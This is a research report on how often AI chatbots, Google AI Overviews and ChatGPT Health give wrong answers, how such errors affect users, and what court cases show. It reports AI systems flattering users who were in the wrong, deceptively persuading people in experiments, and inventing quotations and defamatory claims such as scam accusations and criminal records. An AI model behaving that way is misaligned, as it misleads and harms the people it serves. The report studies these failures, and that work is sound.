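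Out-of-date information was one of the most common factual errors. Three chatbots named Francis as the current pope a month after he died, and one of them, Copilot, gave the date of his death in the same answer. Copilot also relied on a 2006 BBC article to report that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave three quotations. Two were apparently fabricated, and the wording of the third had been changed. The chatbots refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

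The broadcasters have a stake in the results, since they want regulators to act against AI companies and one of them, Canada's CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI over copyright. Blind scoring helped limit bias, as did a second check of every significant issue, though such a check removes false alarms and seldom catches errors that the first journalist missed. The conditions also favoured the chatbots. The broadcasters chose questions they had published something about, and those that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. They also had to settle the questions well in advance, which kept out most breaking stories. The 20% figure for accuracy therefore looks reliable for these questions, while the 45% figure depends much more on how seriously one takes a missing link.

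Journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, so few users are likely to do it.

### Whether the chatbots had improved

The BBC had run a first round alone in December 2024. In the new study, its researchers compared the 362 answers from that round with 237 that BBC journalists scored in 2025. The share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance with samples of this size. Gemini had the largest drop in accuracy problems, from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement.

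Between the rounds, the BBC switched from paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity to free ones, which would tend to hide progress. But the second round had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which chatbots handle badly, and that would exaggerate progress.

The EBU (2025) hoped to continue the study on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published a repeat in 2026. One obstacle is labour, since the 2025 study needed 271 journalists.

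### AI Overviews on a factual benchmark

The EBU left Google's AI Overviews out of its study because Google often showed none for news questions. The New York Times commissioned the best-known test of them from Oumi, an AI start-up, and published it in April 2026. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches taken from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. It ran them in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the answers to the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article.

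The links got worse over the same months. The share of correct answers that were ungrounded, meaning that the linked pages did not fully support them, rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. Combined with the accuracy figures, this means that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. The extra correct answers in February cannot explain the rise in the ungrounded share, which would have reached only about 41% even if all of them had lacked support. Partly supported answers count as ungrounded, though, so some of the links may still have helped readers.

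Some answers were wrong even though they linked to the right page. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's site, which listed him, but answered that there was no record of his induction.

Google's spokesman, Ned Adriance, told the Times that the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA itself contains wrong answers. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong and the overviews answered those questions correctly, the true error rate would be 6% rather than 9%. But Oumi used the same questions in both rounds, so a faulty answer key cannot easily explain the improvement. It also has little bearing on whether the links supported the answers.

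Adriance also objected that the questions do not reflect what people search for, and here he is right. SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model got wrong in screening, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, and it was designed for models without internet access. The screening makes the questions harder than typical ones, but each has a single short answer, which a search engine can often find on one page. Searches about symptoms or legal rights often have no such answer, and a benchmark of names and dates would not have caught the bad dietary advice for cancer patients that the Guardian found.

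The error rate on ordinary searches could therefore be higher or lower than 9%. With 4,326 questions, the margin of error is under one percentage point, but it covers only random variation among questions like SimpleQA's, not any difference between those questions and ordinary searches.

The scoring is also a weakness, because Oumi checked the answers with its own AI model, HallOumi. When nearly all answers are right, wrongly marking even a small share of them as errors distorts the result. A checker that did this to one correct answer in twenty would by itself produce about half of the 9% error rate.

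As The Decoder notes, Oumi also did not test whether users would have done better with ordinary search results, which contain mistakes too. For a rough comparison, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time in Google's own tests when it worked without search. Google says that overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results, and Oumi's figures are consistent with that.

### From a benchmark score to errors per hour

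The Times put the number of wrong answers at "tens of millions" an hour. Google's five trillion searches a year come to about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. This assumes that every search produces an overview, and many do not. The full calculation has three terms:

wrong answers per hour = searches per hour × share of searches that show an overview × share of overviews that are wrong

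Only the first term is reasonably well known. The 13.7% that Xu and colleagues found for trending queries is only a rough guide to the second. The third is uncertain because SimpleQA questions are not typical. The table gives millions of wrong answers an hour under different assumptions.

| Searches that show an overview | 9% of overviews wrong | 3% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 17 | 5.7 |
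| 50% | 26 | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| 25% | 13 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 13.7% | 7.0 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

The figure of 51 million is too high unless overviews do much worse on ordinary searches than on SimpleQA. A few million is easier to defend. Even the lowest figure in the table comes to about 19 million wrong answers a day, so the point about scale still holds after all of these corrections.

A wrong AI answer does not always mislead the user. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read in the AI overview that there were no credible reports of his death. He noticed that this contradicted a Daily Mail headline directly below it about the mystery surrounding Hogan's death.

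### ChatGPT Health and medical emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. The same month, doctors at Mount Sinai in New York tested whether it could correctly rate how urgently a patient needed care. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 descriptions of patients and made 16 versions of each by changing details such as the patient's race and sex. ChatGPT Health answered all 960 versions by choosing one of four letters: stay at home (A), see a doctor within weeks (B), see one within 24 to 48 hours (C), or go to the emergency department now (D). Three physicians had agreed on the right letter, or on two acceptable ones for borderline cases.

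In a widely reported result, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 answers), meaning that it advised less urgent care than the patient needed. All 64 answers concerned either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta), and ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right.

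Pooling the two groups lowers the failure rate from 52% to 17%. The researchers chose the conditions instead of sampling them from real patients, so neither figure is the failure rate for emergencies in general. The 16 versions of each description add little information because they mostly repeat the same medical case.

In the asthma case with test results, the patient had used an inhaler four times in 12 hours with only partial relief. ChatGPT Health treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign, and usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The researchers judged the raised carbon dioxide in the patient's blood and the weak breathing measurements to be signs of approaching respiratory failure.

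ChatGPT Health also overestimated urgency, advising a doctor's visit or more urgent care in 65% of its answers about patients who could safely have stayed at home. This is less dangerous than underestimating urgency, but it wastes appointments and worries people.

ChatGPT Health can display a crisis message when someone describes suicidal thoughts. For a patient who had identified a method of suicide, the message appeared in all 16 versions of the case. When the researchers added laboratory results and vital signs to the same case, it appeared in none. This is a clear fault whatever the correct triage level was, so the finding depends less on medical judgement than the triage results do.

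### How the answer format changed the result

Fraile Navarro, a health informatics researcher in Sydney, and three colleagues suspected that much of the 52% came from the test's format. The Mount Sinai prompt required a single-letter answer, limited the model to the information in the message, and prohibited clarifying questions. Patients don't normally talk to a chatbot this way.

ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, so Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the published cases through six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the same asthma and ketoacidosis cases in 17% of answers. ChatGPT Health had failed on one in four of the same basic versions. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's voice and let the models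 answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. When they kept the patient's voice but asked for a single letter as the answer, it fell to 21%.

In free-form answers to the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically advised the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. Two AI judges had to turn this advice into a letter. They chose C, which counted as a failure. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers considered most of them safe. She also disagreed with the Mount Sinai team that D was the only defensible answer in the asthma case.

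The answer format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment by the same group, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care for an asthma patient in all 25 of its free-form answers, but in none of the 25 where it had to pick a letter. The group first concluded that natural conversation "rescues" the models' triage, but withdrew that claim after the larger experiment suggested the opposite.

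The replication did not test ChatGPT Health, so it cannot rule out failures in that product. Because the models wrote new answers for each format, the researchers cannot say how much of the difference comes from the advice and how much from the scoring. Together, the two studies support a narrower conclusion than the headline. ChatGPT Health handled obvious emergencies well but gave questionable advice on a worsening asthma attack, and nobody knows how often it fails real patients in an emergency. To find out, testers would have to let the chatbot ask questions and give it prepared answers, which neither study did.

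Results for one health product do not carry over to another. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, examined a tool meant for physicians and found that its mistakes tended towards caution. A chatbot's stated confidence also does not help users spot a bad answer. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) describes 23 answers that underrated a psychiatric emergency. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23, as they did for nearly all their other answers.

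### Right once and right every time

Oumi put each question to Google once per round, and a single run cannot show how often the answer would change on a repeat.

Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of inconsistency directly in *Humanity's First Exam*, though for models rather than finished products. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a correct answer every time, across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 86%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached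 92.4%.

Arithmetic explains much of this drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, the chance of four right answers in a row is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. The top five models also solved every family at least once, so they had the necessary ability but did not apply it reliably.

A score like Oumi's 91% could mean that the product always gets the same 9% of questions wrong, or that it gets each question wrong 9% of the time. The total number of wrong answers is the same, but in the first case the company can find the questions that fail and work on them. In the second, a question that passed every test can still fail for the next user, and staff who try to reproduce a complaint will usually see a correct answer.

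The exam's percentages are not everyday error rates, because for each family the researchers started from a question that at least one of five models had failed in four tries. They kept the question only if failing it would look absurd to an ordinary person. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the exam is more relevant to features that analyze photographs than to text summaries.

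The weaker models' results are more worrying for users of free products. One model in the exam got only 18.6% of the families right every time, and companies often put smaller, cheaper models into products with very many users. Gemini's free version was running 2.5 Flash when the EBU tested it and, according to the Mount Sinai team's log, ChatGPT Health ran on a small version of GPT-5. A benchmark score for a company's best model may therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of its free chatbot.

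### Why the rates differ so much

The choice of questions alone can change a measured error rate severalfold. In the EBU study, excluding sourcing problems, 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Unlike the EBU study, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam deliberately used questions that models would fail, because a benchmark that every model passes cannot tell the models apart. Their scores therefore do not estimate how often users encounter an error.

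Error rates depend just as much on what counts as a fault. For the same answers, the EBU's 45% becomes 81% if minor issues count and 20% if only significant inaccuracies do. A companion toolkit to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) lists 38 ways in which an answer can fail, including an over-confident tone and an unsuitable number of sources. Oumi's headline figure measured only factual accuracy. If an overview had to be both correct and fully supported by its links, Oumi's failure rate for February would be 60% instead of 9%. The two audits used questions too different for a fair comparison, but the overviews look better than the EBU's chatbots on facts alone (9% against 20%) and worse on the stricter standard (60% against 45%).

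The share of answers scored as having a significant issue also varied, from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. The German broadcaster DW found such issues in 53% of the answers it scored and accuracy problems in 29%, according to its *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025). Each broadcaster scored about 120 answers to the shared questions, so chance would typically move its result by up to nine points either way, which is too little to explain the range. The chatbots may be worse in some languages, or some journalists may be stricter, but the data can't show which because each broadcaster scored only its own set. Using AI judges does not remove the problem of inconsistent scoring, since the two in the triage replication disagreed on 11.5% of the free answers.

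Finally, the products change faster than auditors can publish. The EBU tested ChatGPT when it was running GPT-4o, but the free version had moved to GPT-5 by the time the study appeared in October 2025. The EBU's scores for individual chatbots, including Gemini's 72%, therefore describe products that have since changed. Oumi's figure rose from 85% to 91% within months. By the time The Decoder covered the 91% result, Google already had a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose hallucination rate in independent tests was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3's. The ChatGPT Health result applies to the version that was running from 9 to 11 January 2026.

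Newer models probably make fewer factual errors than these audits recorded, but their sourcing may not have improved. The upgrade that made Google's overviews more accurate also left more of their correct answers without full support from the cited sources.

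## Experiments on how faulty answers affect the people who read them

An audit measures how often an AI feature is wrong, but a wrong answer harms users only if it changes what they believe or do. Researchers test for such changes in controlled experiments, randomly assigning people to see different kinds of answers, or to use no AI at all, and comparing what the groups decide.

### Medical advice

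In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people judge symptoms. The 1,298 participants, all adults living in the UK, each read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a young man's severe headache after a night out. They chose one of five responses, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right response to each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

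Three groups consulted a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right response about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of just under half.

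Much of the models' knowledge never came up in the chats. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of them, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users also had trouble telling which of the models' suggestions were right. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per chat on average, and 34% of these were right, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers. Users therefore chose little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

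The model also gave some bad advice. When two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, it told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The models usually passed questions from medical licensing exams on the same conditions, and in several cases they scored above 80% while real users succeeded less than 20% of the time. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and had trouble with different scenarios than people did. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, argued in a statement from the University of Oxford (2026) that AI systems need testing with diverse, real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials.

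None of the participants was ill, and the trial ran in autumn 2024. Newer models have more medical knowledge and may be better at prompting users for missing symptoms, but only another trial with real users could show whether this closes the gap.

Doctors have had mixed results with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, and another in which it improved their decisions about patient care but slowed them down. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. The AI in these trials was mostly helpful. When researchers gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations, the clinicians became less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not prevent this.

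### Following wrong answers

People in the medical trial often failed to use good advice. Participants in other experiments accepted bad advice, perhaps because the AI gave them a single confident answer instead of several possibilities.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested 1,372 people across three experiments, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents as the ball's price, but the answer is five.

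Participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, a comparison group had no chatbot. The third experiment instead removed the chatbot for one puzzle. It also tested whether people would be more careful if they earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

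| Share of puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot correct | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on about half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the chatbot affected only those who consulted it, their accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points.

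Payment and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers, from 20.0% to 42.3%. However, they also improved people's unaided performance, so wrong chatbot answers still lowered their performance by about 19 points, compared with 12 points without payment or feedback.

The same data show a large benefit from a chatbot that is usually right. If it is right with probability p, the first experiment's figures predict that users will solve 0.710p + 0.315(1 − p) of the puzzles, which exceeds the unaided share of 0.458 when p is above about 0.36. With a chatbot that is right 91% of the time, the rate Oumi measured for Google's AI Overviews, users would solve about 67%. The calculation assumes that people would follow a more accurate chatbot just as readily, and it treats all errors as equally harmful, which they are not in medicine. Shaw told PsyPost that AI can improve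 judgement in many settings and that the key issue is calibration, meaning people should know when to rely on it.

Without outside help, users are poor at telling whether an AI adviser is reliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five science and logic questions with an AI adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time on the first four. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the consistently right adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the advisers' records made no difference.

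Even feedback did not fully protect people. The first experiment, with 123 students and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, ended with a question on which the student had been unsure. An adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of students, compared with the roughly 40% who would have switched by chance. The researchers had told the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to lie, so an ordinary chatbot that gives a wrong answer by mistake may be less convincing.

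AI advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people earn money for accuracy.

### Flattering answers

Sycophancy is harder to notice when a user asks about a quarrel with a friend than about a puzzle, because a quarrel often has no right answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common sycophancy is. They found that 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models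 sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

Cheng and her colleagues then ran three experiments on 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. For half of them, the model had instructions to treat their behaviour as justified. These users rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the other half did, an increase of 25%. They were also 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

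The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read a single reply. Participants' belief that they were right rose by 62% and 43%, and their willingness to make amends fell by 28% and 21%. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

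The comparison group makes it hard to know how much of this is due to flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the study's preprint that the other model in the live chat was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The gap between the groups therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism. The researchers did not include a neutral group because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured participants' intentions on the day and did not check whether they later apologised.

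In one of the experiments with written dilemmas, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and rated its reply lower, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

### Warning labels

Companies commonly respond to such problems with a label. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels work against sycophancy. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the flattering version of GPT-4o. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The mildest said the chatbot was AI and not human. A stronger one added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the strongest also warned of harm to relationships and well-being.

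The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The two stronger banners made people trust the chatbot slightly less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to return to it. But no banner significantly changed how strongly people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

This null result does not rule out a small benefit. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter, but the data for the two stronger banners are compatible with a reduction in perceived rightness of up to about 0.2. The confidence interval that Cheng and her colleagues published for the live chat implies a difference of roughly 0.6 between flattering and critical models. A strong warning might remove at most about a third of that difference, and the most likely figure is closer to a seventh.

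A plain AI label probably fails because people already know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with about 500 people per group, 98% of those who saw no label still knew this. Nearly 30% of them remembered a label that had never appeared, so users' survey answers about whether they noticed a warning are poor evidence that they read it. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them did reduce persuasion. A label can therefore work if it gives people a specific reason to discount what they are about to read.

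None of these banners was the usual notice that AI can make mistakes. Ibrahim and her colleagues suggest that such notices may be just as weak against false facts, but did not test this. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues read that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically, and many still believed false answers. Everyone got this warning, so the experiments don't show whether participants would have done worse without it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that people stop noticing a warning attached to every answer, and that some may take it as a sign of honesty.

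### Source links

In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), people seldom followed chatbots' links to sources, which limits how much those links can help. ChatGPT's users checked the most, hovering over references about 22% of the time and clicking on them about 12% of the time. Satisfaction was still high, even with chatbots whose references were less accurate.

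People may treat the mere presence of a citation as evidence. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants asked any question they liked and received a short answer from ChatGPT with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the real citations with random ones from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, though participants who checked them trusted the answers less.

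*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which people relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources therefore seem worth including, but a company cannot assume that users have checked an answer just because it gave them links.

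### Longer use

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and people who use a chatbot for months might learn when to distrust it. The results on feedback suggest that they will learn this mainly from questions where they soon find out the right answer. They will discover a mistake about a restaurant's opening hours when they arrive, but may never discover one about diet or a past quarrel.

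Long-term use may also cause harm that short experiments cannot detect. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links generative AI to shorter study time on maths problems and worse retention of what students learned, and reports that calculators and search engines did not have the same effect on retention. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI became worse at diagnosis without it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study in which sycophantic AI made people less satisfied with their real social interactions over time. People can lose skills even if every answer is correct, so skill loss is a separate problem from quality-control failures and a lower error rate would not solve it.

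### Why satisfaction ratings cannot stand in for quality

In the live chat about real conflicts, users rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality than the other chatbot's and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. A company that compared the two in an A/B test on these measures would release the flattering one, and training the next model on the same ratings would probably make the problem worse. The preference might be smaller against a balanced chatbot than against a harshly critical one, but the danger is real, as OpenAI's withdrawn sycophantic update to ChatGPT illustrates.

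Ratings are also a poor guide to factual errors. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to a chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without it (77% against 65%), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers.

Users can give useful ratings when they know the correct answer. The students who learned it after each conversation rated the consistently wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the consistently right one. A company can therefore give some weight to complaints about code that does not run, but much less to approval of health advice.

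The stronger warning banners made people less inclined to return but did not make them noticeably less susceptible to flattery. A company that used them would therefore lose some usage while giving its users little protection.

A better test would score the decisions users reach on questions with known answers and compare them with those of people using ordinary search. The medical trial did this, and paying its 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900, which is not expensive for a large technology company.

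## What court cases and regulators' investigations establish about harm

Researchers cannot ethically expose volunteers to the worst outcomes of a faulty AI feature, such as a ruined reputation or death, so evidence about these outcomes comes mainly from lawsuits and regulators' files. But most cases against AI companies have not yet reached the stage where the company must hand over its records.

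### How much a legal document proves

A complaint contains only allegations, and anyone can file one. The company may ask the judge to dismiss the case before the two sides exchange evidence. In the United States, the judge then assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. A ruling at this stage that the case may proceed is therefore not a finding about what the product did.

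If the case continues, it enters discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. A judge or jury then weighs the evidence and makes findings of fact. Many cases settle before that, without a finding. A settlement is weak evidence of fault, because a company may pay just to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

Courts can also issue temporary orders to prevent harm before a trial. These orders require some evidence, but less proof than a final judgment.

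| Case | Legal status | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Two publishers against Google, Munich | Temporary injunction on provisional findings | Granted 28 May 2026; Google plans to appeal |
| Robby Starbuck against Google, Delaware | Ruling that the case may proceed | Judge refused to dismiss it on 24 July 2026 |
| The Raine family and others against OpenAI, San Francisco | Allegations | Judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026 |
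| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg against OpenAI, federal court | Ruling that the case may proceed | Judge refused to dismiss or pause it in April 2026 |
| Alleged stalking victim against OpenAI, San Francisco | Temporary restraining order | Granted 13 April 2026, to last until a hearing on 6 May |
| Mark Walters against OpenAI, Georgia | Judgment for OpenAI after discovery | Decided 19 May 2025 |

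None of these cases has produced a finding, after a full trial, that an AI feature harmed someone.

### The publishers that Google linked to scams

In January 2026, Google's AI Overview answered a search about whether a Munich publisher's online shop was a scam. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the shop's name. The overview began with "yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed signs of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions they did not know they were buying, and advised readers what to do.

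A publisher and one of its subsidiaries took Google to the Munich regional court. The judgment, LG München I (2026), found that Google's AI overview had linked them to unrelated companies. None of the pages the overview cited made that connection. The first was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it did not mention the publishers.

Google's complaints process did not solve the problem quickly. When the publishers' lawyers wrote on 2 February, Google replied the same day that it could not handle complaints sent to that e-mail address, and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews were different, and some included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

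Google's main defence was that the overview only presented other people's information. German courts hold a search engine operator liable for the pages it lists only if it ignores a notice of an obvious violation. This is because people need search engines to use the web, and an operator cannot investigate every page it lists. The Munich judges held that neither reason applies to AI Overviews, because people can search without a summary and Google can compare a summary with the pages behind it. The overview also used its own wording and structure, and made claims that appeared in none of its sources. If Google were not responsible for those claims, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, because the linked websites had never made them.

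Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges answered that the overview was a complete statement that gave readers no reason to check it. Similarly, under German law, a newspaper publisher can be liable for a false headline even if readers could find the truth inside the paper. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to read every linked page anyway. Their reasoning is consistent with the finding that people seldom follow chatbots' source links.

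Because the claims were so damaging, Google had to show that they were true. It pointed to online reviews in which customers complained about undelivered subscriptions and poor service. The judges did not accept anonymous reviews as proof, and none of the reviews described customers being tricked into a subscription.

Finally, Google said that the text no longer appeared. This did not satisfy the judges, because Google had not signed a binding promise and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the statements again. A company whose product writes a new answer each time cannot be sure what the next reader will see, the way a publisher can after withdrawing a printed article.

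The injunction bans Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers lost on two points because they had not shown that an alleged partnership with a debt collector was false, and because another statement they objected to appeared in neither overview.

The decision is good evidence that the overview made false claims, although the judges relied partly on a sworn statement and held no full trial. It is much weaker evidence of the damage. The judges thought the claims could seriously hurt the publishers' business, but they did not have to measure lost sales or count readers. They also did not have to decide whether Google had been careless, because this kind of injunction does not require fault.

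They also left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because these publishers had complained. A duty that begins with a complaint would mainly require Google to handle complaints well, while an earlier duty would require it to stop such claims from appearing at all.

Google told reporters that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it would appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). It told The Decoder that overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That may be how they are designed, but none of the pages the overview cited connected the publishers to the scams.

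### Starbuck against Google

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, is suing Google over statements he says its AI products invented about him. His suit lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, including claims that he had been accused of raping a minor, had a criminal record and had shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says all of them are false and that the products also made up sources for them. He is asking for $15 million, according to PPC Land (2025).

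In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the judge denied Google's motion to dismiss but stressed that she was not endorsing Starbuck's account (Adams, 2026). At this stage, Delaware requires only that a claim could conceivably succeed, a lower standard than federal courts apply. For this motion, Google did not claim that the statements were true, and it accepted that AI output can be defamatory. It contested three other elements of the claim.

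The first was publication, which means that someone other than Starbuck must have received the statements. Starbuck described two unnamed people who had asked him about statements they had received from Google's AI. He also alleged that, according to the AI's own output, it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck could not portray the AI's output as habitually false and then rely on it as evidence. Adams replied that the number was at least possible and could be tested in discovery.

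The number is almost worthless as evidence of scale, because chatbots do not normally have access to records of other people's conversations, and a precise figure with no source is a typical fabrication. Another alleged admission, that the AI had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked, is equally weak evidence. The judge called the theory sensational but declined to disregard it before discovery.

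The second element was the state of mind of the people responsible. Both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure for this motion. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning those responsible knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Google argued that its warnings to users about errors were evidence against malice. Starbuck answered that he had complained on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and that Google's legal department had received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements came after the second letter.

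Those letters are potentially Starbuck's best evidence, but neither side gave the court a copy, so it is unclear which falsehoods they mentioned. At trial he will have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the right people at Google knew about the problem and did nothing. For the third element, damages, Starbuck described fears of an attack on his family, and the judge held that emotional distress was enough for now.

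Google said publicly that the claims mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard, its earlier chatbot, and that it had addressed those hallucinations in 2023. This account is hard to reconcile with a list of statements dated 2025. If the list is accurate, either the fix did not carry over to later products or it corrected only particular answers.

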